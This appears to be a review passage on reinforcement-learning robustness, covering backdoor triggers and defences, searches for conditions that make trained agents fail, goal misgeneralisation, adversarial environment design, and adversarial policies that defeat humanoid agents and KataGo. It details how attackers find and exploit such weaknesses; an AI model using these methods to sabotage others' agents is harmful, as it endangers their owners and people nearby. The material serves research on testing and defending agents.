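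In Breakout, the trigger reduced the average score from 445 to 33, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 518. In a two-player game where one player tries to get past the other, the trigger reduced the win rate from 48.7% to 18.3%, and BehaviorGuard raised it to 47.8%. BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes, including calibration, while SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy, took almost seven hours.

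The defended agent under attack surprisingly outscores a normal one, even though its replacement actions depend on the time step and not on what is happening in the game. Yu and colleagues suggest a regularising effect, and the Breakout scores also vary a lot between episodes. A memorised sequence may work in an Atari game that unfolds similarly each time, but it would be dangerous in traffic. The five-step delay is another weakness. It is short enough for Breakout, where TrojDRL's triggers took at least 20 frames on average to make the agent lose a life, but a trigger that lasts one step would never activate the correction.

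BehaviorGuard's tests include fixed patches, patches that move between the corners of the screen, and sequences of actions by opponents or teammates. The main experiments for both defences do not cover printed triggers on real robots, sensor readings within their normal range, or Daze. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who deliberately keep the drift score low, and they expect the defence to need recalibration when conditions change.

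Daze would be a particularly hard test for both defences because they need recordings of clean behaviour, and a victim who has only the malicious simulator has no clean environment to record in. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the victim can inspect, but an attacker could disguise the random actions as *domain randomisation*, the common practice of randomly varying a simulator so that policies will work on real machines.

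## Finding the situations a trained agent has not learned to handle

A backdoor attacker tampers with training to create a situation in which the agent fails. Most agents fail in some situations even without tampering, because training cannot cover everything they will meet. An attacker who finds such a situation only has to bring it about.

### Average return and the attacker's minimum

Let c stand for the conditions of an episode, such as the layout of a maze, the grip of a floor or a robot's starting pose, and let J(π; c) be the policy's expected return under those conditions. The generalisation gap compares the average of J(π; c) over training conditions with its average over unseen ones. An attacker who wants a low return looks for a single condition instead,

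min over c in C of J(π; c),

where C is the set of conditions that the attacker can bring about.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point in 999 of 1,000 equally likely conditions and 0 in the other one. Its average return is 0.999. A tester who runs it 1,000 times, choosing the condition independently at random each time, misses the failure with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that probability to 5% takes about 3,000 tests. An attacker who also searches at random needs 1,000 tries on average to find the failure. After finding it once, they can recreate the condition in every episode, which lowers the agent's average return from 0.999 to 0.

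The attack depends on the failure being repeatable. If the agent fails only half the time in the bad condition, the attacker can lower the return only to 0.5. The attack also depends on C. A thunderstorm that blinds a drone lowers its average return, but an attacker can't cause one. The tester could avoid the 37% risk by trying each of the 1,000 conditions once, but most tasks have far too many conditions for that.

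### Measuring overfitting with generated levels

Researchers used to train and test game-playing agents on the same levels, so an agent that had memorised the levels scored as well as one that had learned to play. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun to tell these agents apart. CoinRun is a platform game with about 4.3 billion possible levels, each generated by a program from a number. The agent starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by collecting the coin at the far right. Touching any obstacle on the way is fatal.

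They trained each agent for 256 million steps, on between 100 and 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. They then tested the agents on new levels from the same generator, without further learning. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network and a deeper one, averaged over five runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
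|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points. With 16,000, the deeper network's gap was only 0.3 points, but the network still failed on 2.2% of new levels. An attacker who could choose the level would need about 45 random tries to see it fail. They would then have to replay that level to check that the failure recurs, because some failures come from randomness in the agent's own actions. A small gap means new levels are about as easy for the agent as familiar ones, but it doesn't rule out levels on which the agent always fails.

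Overfitting was worse in a maze game, where agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes but only 68% of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues reduced the gap in CoinRun with several techniques from image classification, such as penalising large weights and masking random parts of the image. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these. Combining the classification techniques added little, perhaps because they address the same causes of overfitting.

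Procgen, which followed in 2020, extended the approach to 16 games, and agents usually train on 200 levels of each. All levels of a game share the same rules and rewards, so Procgen tests whether agents can handle new layouts, not new physics or goals. Researchers were still looking for a dependable solution in 2026. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) finds that many methods that try to improve generalisation by removing information from the agent's input are unreliable. The paper reports a significant improvement on Procgen tasks with its own method, which learns which relations between parts of the state to ignore.

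The generalisation gap itself is also open to question. The subtitle of *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) names three complications, "Action Rules, Residual Entropy, and the Missing Random Floor". The random floor is the score an agent would get by acting at random. Suppose an agent scores 90 on training levels and 70 on new ones, a gap of 20. If random play scores 60, the agent has lost two-thirds of its advantage over random play, but if random play scores 0, it has lost only 22%.

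The action rule matters because a policy outputs probabilities, and the experimenter must choose how to turn them into actions. Suppose an agent facing an unfamiliar wall gives "walk" a probability of 0.6 and "jump" 0.4. If it always takes the most likely action, it stays at the wall for ever, but if it samples from the probabilities, it has a 92% chance of jumping within five steps. The same network could therefore have a large gap under the first rule and a small one under the second, and an attacker would prefer to face an agent that uses the first.

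### Learning where rare failures lie

Random testing becomes impractical when failures are rare and severe. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without a fault. The company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that its car is good enough to release.

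They looked for a way to spend the tests on the conditions most likely to cause trouble. Let f\*(x) be the probability that the agent fails when an episode starts from condition x. If the tester knew f\*, the fastest way to see a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the x where f\* is highest. But learning f\* requires examples of failure, and one of their agents failed only once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore learned from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often:

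1. **Record.** During training, save each starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed.
2. **Predict.** Train a network f to predict failure from these records.
3. **Select.** Draw a batch of starting conditions from their normal distribution and keep the one to which f assigns the highest risk.
4. **Run.** Start the finished agent from that condition. If it succeeds, go back to step 3 with a new batch.

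Only the last step requires running the agent, which uses the most resources. The values of f can be badly wrong without harming the search, provided f ranks the conditions well.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car and on a simulated human body that had to stay standing. The car's starting condition was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The body's starting condition was its initial pose, and falling counted as a failure. They evaluated five agents in each task, and the table gives the medians.

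| | Racing car | Standing body |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Expected time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Expected time, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Including the time spent training f reduces the time saving to a factor of 27 for the car and 61 for the body. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the body fall once, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on. A tester who ran an ordinary number of episodes would probably have concluded that the body never fell.

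A simpler method replays the starting conditions that caused failures during training. In the median case, it took about 10,000 episodes to find a fall, but for one agent none of the replayed conditions caused one. An agent can learn to handle the cases it failed on and still fail in others.

Finding a failure doesn't show how common failures are, and counting failures in tests that focus on hard conditions would exaggerate the rate. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with *importance sampling*. They weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the normal probability of condition x and q(x) is the probability that the tester chooses it.

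In the earlier example with 1,000 conditions, suppose f singles out 10 suspicious ones, including the one that causes failure, and the tester spends half the tests on them. The bad condition then comes up in 5% of tests instead of 0.1%. Each failure is weighted by 0.001/0.05 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is still correct on average, at 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The chance of missing the failure in 100 tests falls from 90% to 0.6%. But if the tester never chooses the bad condition, the estimate stays at zero however many tests they run.

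The guided method needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate for the car to within a factor of three, 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the body, the guided method needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. Better estimates also help a designer choose between agents. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent, random testing recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version selected using the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

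The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions, so it may miss a weakness that appeared late in training. It also uses training records, which outsiders seldom have, so it gives the designer an advantage over an attacker. This advantage is limited because Uesato and colleagues search only among conditions that the agent could have met in training. A low failure rate on generated tracks does not show that the agent can handle a track the generator would never produce, and an attacker may be able to build one.

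### Mazes designed to make an agent fail

A search can also change the environment. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents that navigate generated 3D mazes from a first-person view and, on average, perform as well as people. The researchers then optimised the structure of the mazes to make the agents perform as badly as possible.

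*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), which discusses this work and that of Uesato and colleagues, describes the method as derivative-free optimisation of the agent's expected reward. The method tries candidate mazes, measures the agent's score in each, and uses the scores to choose the next candidates. Because it doesn't need gradients, an attacker who can run the agent but can't see its weights could also use it.

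The search found mazes in which the agents completely failed to reach the goal, although random sampling almost never produced a maze with a high failure rate. Some of the mazes it found were surprisingly simple. The failures often persisted after the researchers removed many walls, so maze difficulty does not explain them.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred to other agents, including some with significantly different network architectures. This suggests that the failures come partly from the training mazes, not just from one network's weights. An attacker who can't experiment on the victim can therefore use a surrogate agent to search for mazes that cause failures, but would still need to be able to change the victim's maze. Changing the environment is easy in a game with user-made levels and possible in a warehouse with movable shelves, but much harder on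 public roads.

### Shifted and rotated frames

A large change to a camera image can still leave the scene easy for a person to recognise. Korkmaz's *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* examines natural changes such as shifting or rotating the frame. It reports that a policy is highly sensitive in many more directions than the worst-case perturbations that attackers compute from its weights, and that natural changes can reveal these directions without any access to the policy. For example, someone could rotate a robot's view by loosening its camera mount.

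Limits on how much each pixel can change don't describe such an attack well. If a Pong image shifts one pixel to the right, the pixels along the edges of a white ball change by the full range from 0 to 1, which is 1,000 times the ε = 0.001 of the early Atari attacks. Adversarial training against small perturbations doesn't include shifted frames like this.

Korkmaz also reports that adversarially trained agents can cope worse with natural changes than agents trained in the ordinary way. One possible reason is that a policy can become insensitive to faint patterns by relying more on strong features, such as an object's exact position on the screen, and a shift alters these features.

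Evidence from Li and colleagues suggests the opposite, although they weren't replying to Korkmaz. They analysed how policies behave near the end of training, found a link between robustness and generalisation, and suggest that sufficient robustness may improve generalisation. But they study robustness to small perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. A policy could generalise better to slightly different states and still fail when the whole image rotates. Because adversarial training can lower normal return, a fair test would expose agents with similar normal returns to both kinds of change.

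### Lost competence and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can fail in a new situation because it lacks the skill to cope or because it competently pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so "collect the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) distinguished between these two goals by moving the coin at test time. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

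*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes "run to the end" as a *proxy goal*, one that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not in deployment. In the paper's example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. If the cheese is always in the same corner during training, the mouse may later go to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

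An agent that dies at the first obstacle and one that runs past the coin to the end of the level both score 0, so the return alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure. A tester also has to record what the agent did, such as how far it got and whether it passed within reach of the coin.

Lost competence and misgeneralised goals are useful to different attackers. Lost competence suits someone who only wants the agent to fail, such as a competitor who wants a delivery robot to get stuck. The robot's resulting behaviour is hard to predict, so the attacker has little control over the outcome. An agent with a misgeneralised goal keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a proxy for the intended goal, so an attacker who can move the proxy can direct the agent.

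Suppose a warehouse robot was trained to deliver parcels to a shelf that always had a green lamp above it, and it learned to follow the lamp rather than go to that shelf. A thief could then redirect the parcels by hanging the lamp over another shelf. The thief needs only the lamp, whereas the steering attacks described earlier would require the robot's weights and control of its camera images. But the thief can't make the robot do just anything, as those attackers can, and has to find out which proxy for the goal it follows. Even the random seed used in training can determine whether an agent follows an object's colour or its shape, so two robots with the same training data may respond differently.

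Procgen was designed to encourage agents to generalise, yet agents trained on it failed in Langosco and colleagues' slightly modified versions of its games. More varied training reduced the problem. But varying the layout of the levels does not help much if the coin is always at the end, because the agent still has no evidence that the coin and the end of the level are different things.

### When a search is an attack

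Designers and attackers can use the same search. It is testing when the agent's owner has agreed to it, the failures happen where they can't hurt anyone, and the results go to people who can repair the agent or keep it out of service. It is part of an attack when someone uses the results to make the agent fail in deployment, against the owner's interests. An attacker may do all the searching on a private copy of the agent or on a substitute, so the owner sees nothing until the attack.

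Kohli and colleagues compare adversarial testing to red-teaming, in which a software company has its own people try to break into its systems. They note that adversarial testing also covers failures that arise without an attacker, such as when an agent generalises poorly. A designer who worries only about these natural failures needs to know how often they will occur. That depends on how likely the conditions that cause them are, so a search should stay within realistic conditions.

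A designer who worries about attackers has to consider every condition in C, however unlikely it is to occur by chance. Suppose an agent always fails in 20 equally rare conditions, and the designer finds 19 of them through testing and fixes them. The natural failure rate falls by 95%, but if the attacker can bring about the remaining condition, the minimum return in C does not change.

### Training on varied environments

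The most direct remedy is to train the agent on more varied conditions. The CoinRun results show how much this can help with new layouts, and those of Langosco and colleagues suggest that it also helps with misgeneralised goals. But if the designer draws conditions at random, rare ones have little effect on training. Learning to handle a condition that occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes raises the average return by at most 0.1% of the return from a single success.

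Designers can instead train for the worst case, with the same max-min objective they use against perturbations. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of robustness, safety and generalisation, applies this objective to transitions and rewards that may take any values within a permitted set. It also describes a compromise, *distributionally robust* training, in which the probabilities of the conditions are uncertain and the policy has to do well on average under the least favourable probabilities.

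Suppose a robot can walk fast or slowly. The fast gait earns 10 on a dry floor and 2 on a wet one, while the slow gait earns 5 on both. If the floor is wet 1% of the time, the fast gait is better, earning 9.92 on average. But it earns only 2 in the worst case, a wet floor, so worst-case training produces the slow gait and gives up nearly half the average return. If the designer assumes only that the floor is wet at most 10% of the time, the fast gait earns at least 9.2 on average and is still better.

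The compromise is sensible for natural variation, but someone with a bucket of water can make the floor wet every time. The assumption that the floor is wet at most 10% of the time is then false, and the fast gait earns 2. The slow gait is better when the floor is wet more than 62.5% of the time.

Worst-case training is also hard to compute. According to Xu and colleagues, it is NP-hard for a general set of possible environments. Assuming that uncertainty is independent across states makes the problem manageable, but it can make policies too cautious, because the worst case may then combine conditions that would never occur together.

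### Letting an adversary choose the environments

A designer can train a second program to generate the conditions instead of listing them in advance. If the program is trained only to minimise the agent's return, it soon learns to build impossible environments, such as a maze with a wall around the goal. Every policy earns 0 in such an environment, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Researchers therefore often have the adversary maximise the agent's regret, measured against the best policy for condition c:

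regret(π, c) = max over π′ of J(π′; c) − J(π; c).

An impossible maze has a regret of 0, because no policy can do better, and so does a maze that the agent already solves perfectly. A maze in which the agent earns 0.2 and the best policy would earn 0.9 has a regret of 0.7, so the adversary prefers it. Nobody knows the best policy for every new maze, so a method called PAIRED trains another agent and estimates the regret as the difference between the two agents' returns.

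Regret can also help with misgeneralised goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret, which means making the agent's largest regret in any environment as small as possible. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one of 1,000 CoinRun levels. An agent that ignores it and runs to the end loses only 0.001 of the average return, but its regret on that level is close to 1, so an adversary that looks for regret will keep choosing such levels until the agent learns to collect the coin. This can't work if the generator always puts the coin at the end, because an agent that just runs to the end then has no regret on any level.

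In practice, an adversary may fail to find useful environments. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports experiments in which PAIRED's adversary could place up to 25 blocks in a maze, but used fewer and fewer as training went on, until its mazes were almost empty. Modified versions of the adversary overcame this problem.

A perfect measure of regret can also misdirect training. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes a test in which the adversary could choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones. In the T-shaped mazes, the agent earns +1 if it reaches the goal and −1 if it doesn't. An agent that can't tell which arm of the T contains the goal earns 0 on average, while a policy that knew the right arm would earn 1. The regret is therefore 1, and training can't reduce it. In an ordinary maze where the best possible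 return is 0.9, regret can't exceed 0.9 even if the agent fails every time, so the adversary always chooses the T to maximise regret.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) tested a method that replays the levels with the highest regret. The method trained its agents almost exclusively on T-mazes, and they did poorly on ordinary mazes. The paper's own method, ReMiDi, did better. In a second test, the adversary could blindfold the agent by setting its observations to zero, and the replay method chose almost only blindfolded levels. Its agents still solved many of the test mazes, so a poor choice of training levels doesn't always prevent an agent from learning to handle others.

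How far such training generalises depends on how different the test environments are. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) tested agents on unfamiliar classes of maze, including a spiral labyrinth, a grid of 16 rooms and mazes in which the agent has to back out of dead ends. It used three of these mazes to choose the training settings, so the newly introduced mazes are a better test of how agents handle unfamiliar ones. But two of the new mazes were a rotated labyrinth and another variant of a dead-end maze, and all of them kept the same rules of movement. Success in them is weak evidence that an agent could handle a slippery floor, a tilted camera or a player who behaves unlike any it has met, unless the designer has included such conditions among those the adversary can choose.

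## Opponents that defeat strong agents by unfamiliar play

An attacker who shares a game, a market or a road with the victim can create unfamiliar situations by acting in it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this attack. An *adversarial policy* controls another agent in the environment and is trained to make the victim fail. The attacker doesn't tamper with the victim's sensors, rewards or training records. For example, a driver can change what a self-driving car's camera shows only by driving somewhere, not by altering chosen pixels or making a building vanish. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but can't rewrite other people's orders.

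### Training against a fixed victim

In a game for two agents, the next state depends on the attacker's action a_α and the victim's action a_ν. As with learned perturbation attacks, a fixed victim policy π_ν becomes part of the attacker's environment:

P_α(s′|s, a_α) = Σ over a_ν of π_ν(a_ν|s) P(s′|s, a_α, a_ν).

The attacker's reward averages over the victim's actions in the same way, so training the attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times but doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because designers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

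Few owners would let a stranger play millions of practice games against their agent, so an attacker usually needs a copy of the victim to train against. In *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper (2021) explored attackers that train against an imitation of the victim learned from recorded play. Casper describes the thesis's findings as preliminary.

### Exploitability and self-play

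*Exploitability* measures how much a policy can lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is

max over π_α of u(π_α, π_ν) − v,

where u is the attacker's expected payoff and v is the payoff the attacker would get if both sides played perfectly. Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, for an average payoff of 0.25. Since v is 0, the player's exploitability is 0.25. An attacker who only tried rock would break even and might conclude that the player had no weakness. Any trained attacker therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, as a learned perturbation attack does for the worst-case loss.

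Designers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This can leave weaknesses for an opponent to exploit. Some idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit, but an agent that only learns to beat its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it might move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but loses every round to an opponent that plays the right counter.

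Self-play can also settle at a point where no small change would improve either player, even though a very different strategy would win. The agent then trains only against opponents that play much as it does. An attacker trained from random weights need not learn that style.

### Humanoids that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play in games between simulated robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In *Kick and Defend*, one humanoid takes a penalty and the other keeps goal. In *Sumo Humans*, the last humanoid standing wins, and *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged bodies. Each agent receives its opponent's joint positions as well as readings from its own body.

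The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many, and received a reward only at the end of each episode, based on whether they won or lost. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86% of episodes this way, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The attacking goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and beat most kickers more often than normal goalkeepers did. Lying down loses immediately in sumo, so the attacker knelt in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% and 45% of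 episodes against the other two victims, less often than the best normal opponents did.

The researchers tested whether the victim was reacting to what it saw. They hid the opponent by replacing the victim's readings of its position with fixed values typical of the start of an episode. The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass, including against a runner they later retrained on a mixture of both blockers.

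| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversarial blocker wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Original, opponent hidden | 78% | 1% |
| Retrained against both | 57% | About 10% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal blocker but was almost unbeatable against the adversarial one, which had not been physically stopping it. An ideal reasoner never does worse for having more information, because it can ignore what doesn't help, but these runners could not ignore the sight of the adversarial blocker lying on the floor.

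### Whether unfamiliarity explains the losses

The victims' network activations support the explanation that victims lose because they face unfamiliar states. Gleave and colleagues recorded each victim's activations during play against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Activations during play against the adversarial policy were the least likely under this model, and were more scattered than those against a normal opponent.

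A second comparison shows that unfamiliar play alone is not enough to defeat a strong agent. An opponent that moves at random is also unlike anything in self-play, and the victim's activations against it were only slightly more likely than those against a trained attacker. Yet random opponents, and limp ones that exerted no force, won less than 1% of the time in the sumo games and You Shall Not Pass. The attacker's training evidently searches unfamiliar states for the few that lead the victim to act badly. Kick and Defend is a partial exception. Random and limp goalkeepers won 30–50% of episodes there, perhaps because the kickers often miss without any interference.

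These results also suggest that an alarm for unusual activations would be unreliable. In Sumo Humans, two normal opponents that were not used to fit the statistical model produced activations as unlikely as the random player's, so the alarm would have gone off just because their style was different.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of their observations. The opponent's joint positions make up 24 of the victim's inputs in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where the attack did much worse. This fits the idea, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation, that a four-legged body is harder to topple.

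### Retraining against one attacker

An obvious defence is to train the victim further against the adversary. In You Shall Not Pass, this reduced the adversary's win rate from over 80% to about 10%. However, a victim trained further only against the adversary could no longer play well against a normal opponent, and one trained against both still did somewhat worse against the normal opponent than before.

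When Gleave and colleagues used the same method to train new attackers against both retrained runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner up, whereas the first attacker had never needed to touch it. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining had removed one kind of weakness, and hoped that many rounds of retraining with varied attackers would protect against more.

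### A superhuman Go program

The humanoids were clumsy even in normal play, so their failures might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by attacking KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a tree search to look ahead. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

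The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. They searched ahead, using the network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker loses every game to a superhuman opponent and learns little, so training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. Once KataGo followed a simple rule against passing early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

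The researchers then attacked KataGo with this rule in place and found a deeper weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Giving KataGo more search made the attack succeed less often but did not prevent it.

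| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

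The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. This counts against researchers' earlier argument that such circles become rarer in real games as players improve, so that training for average strength would also remove the worst weaknesses. Training the attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, but others can use the result without repeating that search.

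Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost never leave a human professional losing. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong programs.

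The trained attacker did less well against programs it had not practised on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it repeatedly got the other programs' moves wrong. A person who understands the trick can adapt to a different opponent. People may therefore be a greater danger to a closed program than the trained attacker is, because an attacker can find the weakness in an open program and teach others to exploit it.

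### Defending KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. But after further training against the defended program, it used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 at 100,000 visits.

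*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence, *iterated adversarial training*, alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, which processes the whole board differently from KataGo's convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large rings. The table shows the results for attackers trained after each defence was in place.

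| Defence | New attacker | Visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
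| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevents it from taking a stone back. The attack does not use a ring. KataGo had trained with this rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids, but it still gave the stones away. The attack used 6% as much computing as KataGo's own training.

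All three defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker, whose training had plateaued, won almost no games when the victim searched more. The program also quickly learned to beat any fixed attacker. After each round of the second defence, it won over 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so the defenders ran out of resources before they had found all the attacks.

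The convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause, because the new transformer program is vulnerable too. At 512 visits it lost 2.5% of its games even to the original attacker, which had never played against it and loses to human amateurs. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, though they can't rule out a more general limit of deep learning. A lack of examples doesn't fully explain the failures. The defended programs had trained on many games with ring positions and still misjudged rings of another size or with other stones inside, whereas a human beginner who has understood one ring can defend against the rest.

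Tseng and colleagues suggest two defences that they did not test. Training against a varied population of opponents might uncover such tricks earlier. The victim could also keep learning while someone is trying to exploit it, although an opponent could then influence what it learns.

### Attackers with partial control

A humanoid that lies on the floor during a penalty shoot-out is easy to notice. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, study an attacker who has only partly taken over another agent, as in a hijacking that meets resistance. At each step the agent follows the attacker with probability ε_π and its normal policy π̂_α otherwise:

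π(a|s) = (1 − ε_π) π̂_α(a|s) + ε_π π_α(a|s).

The attack budget ε_π ranges from 0, where there is no attack, to 1, where the attacker has full control, as in the experiments with humanoids and Go. A small budget limits both the harm and the visible change. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's return can change by at most 2ε_π/(1 − γ)². The distribution of states the two agents visit can shift by at most 2γε_π/(1 − γ), summed over all states.

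These bounds rule out very little unless the budget is tiny. With γ = 0.9, a return cannot exceed 10 and the first bound is 200ε_π, so it rules out nothing once the budget reaches 5%. The second bound is 18ε_π and no shift can exceed 2, so it rules out nothing above a budget of about 11%. For larger budgets, the evidence that partial control makes attacks less visible comes from experiments. In simulated robot sumo, Liu and colleagues compared two attackers that won equally often, and the one with a 20% budget changed the states that the victim observed much less than the one with full control.

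### A defence with a proof

Liu and colleagues also prove that a form of adversarial training finds the victim policy with the best worst-case return. Ordinary adversarial training, in which both sides learn at the same speed, can cycle through policies without converging, as self-play can.

One remedy is to let the attacker learn much faster than the victim. In one version, the attacker finds its best response before the victim takes each small learning step. In the other, both take one step at a time, but the attacker's steps are far larger. The victim therefore always faces close to its worst possible opponent, and every step reduces its exploitability instead of countering the attacker's latest strategy. A rock-paper-scissors player trained this way learns to choose each move a third of the time, because the attacker immediately exploits any preference.

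The theorem guarantees that the victim's exploitability, averaged over training, comes within any chosen δ of the lowest possible value. The number of steps grows only polynomially with 1/δ, the number of states and actions, and the length of the game. It rests on several conditions:

- The policies are tables with a separate probability for every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks.
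- The starting states give both sides a reasonable chance of reaching the states that matter. A number called the mismatch coefficient measures this, and it must not be too large.
- The attacker learns much faster than the victim. For the version with single steps, the learning rates shrink like δ⁴ for the attacker and δ⁸ for the victim, so at δ = 0.1 they differ by a factor of about 10,000.
- The designer knows the other agent's normal policy and the attack budget.

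Scaling polynomially with the number of states doesn't help in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² states, or with a humanoid, which has infinitely many because its joint positions vary continuously. Even the most robust policy that exists, which the theorem guarantees, may still lose often if the game favours the attacker.

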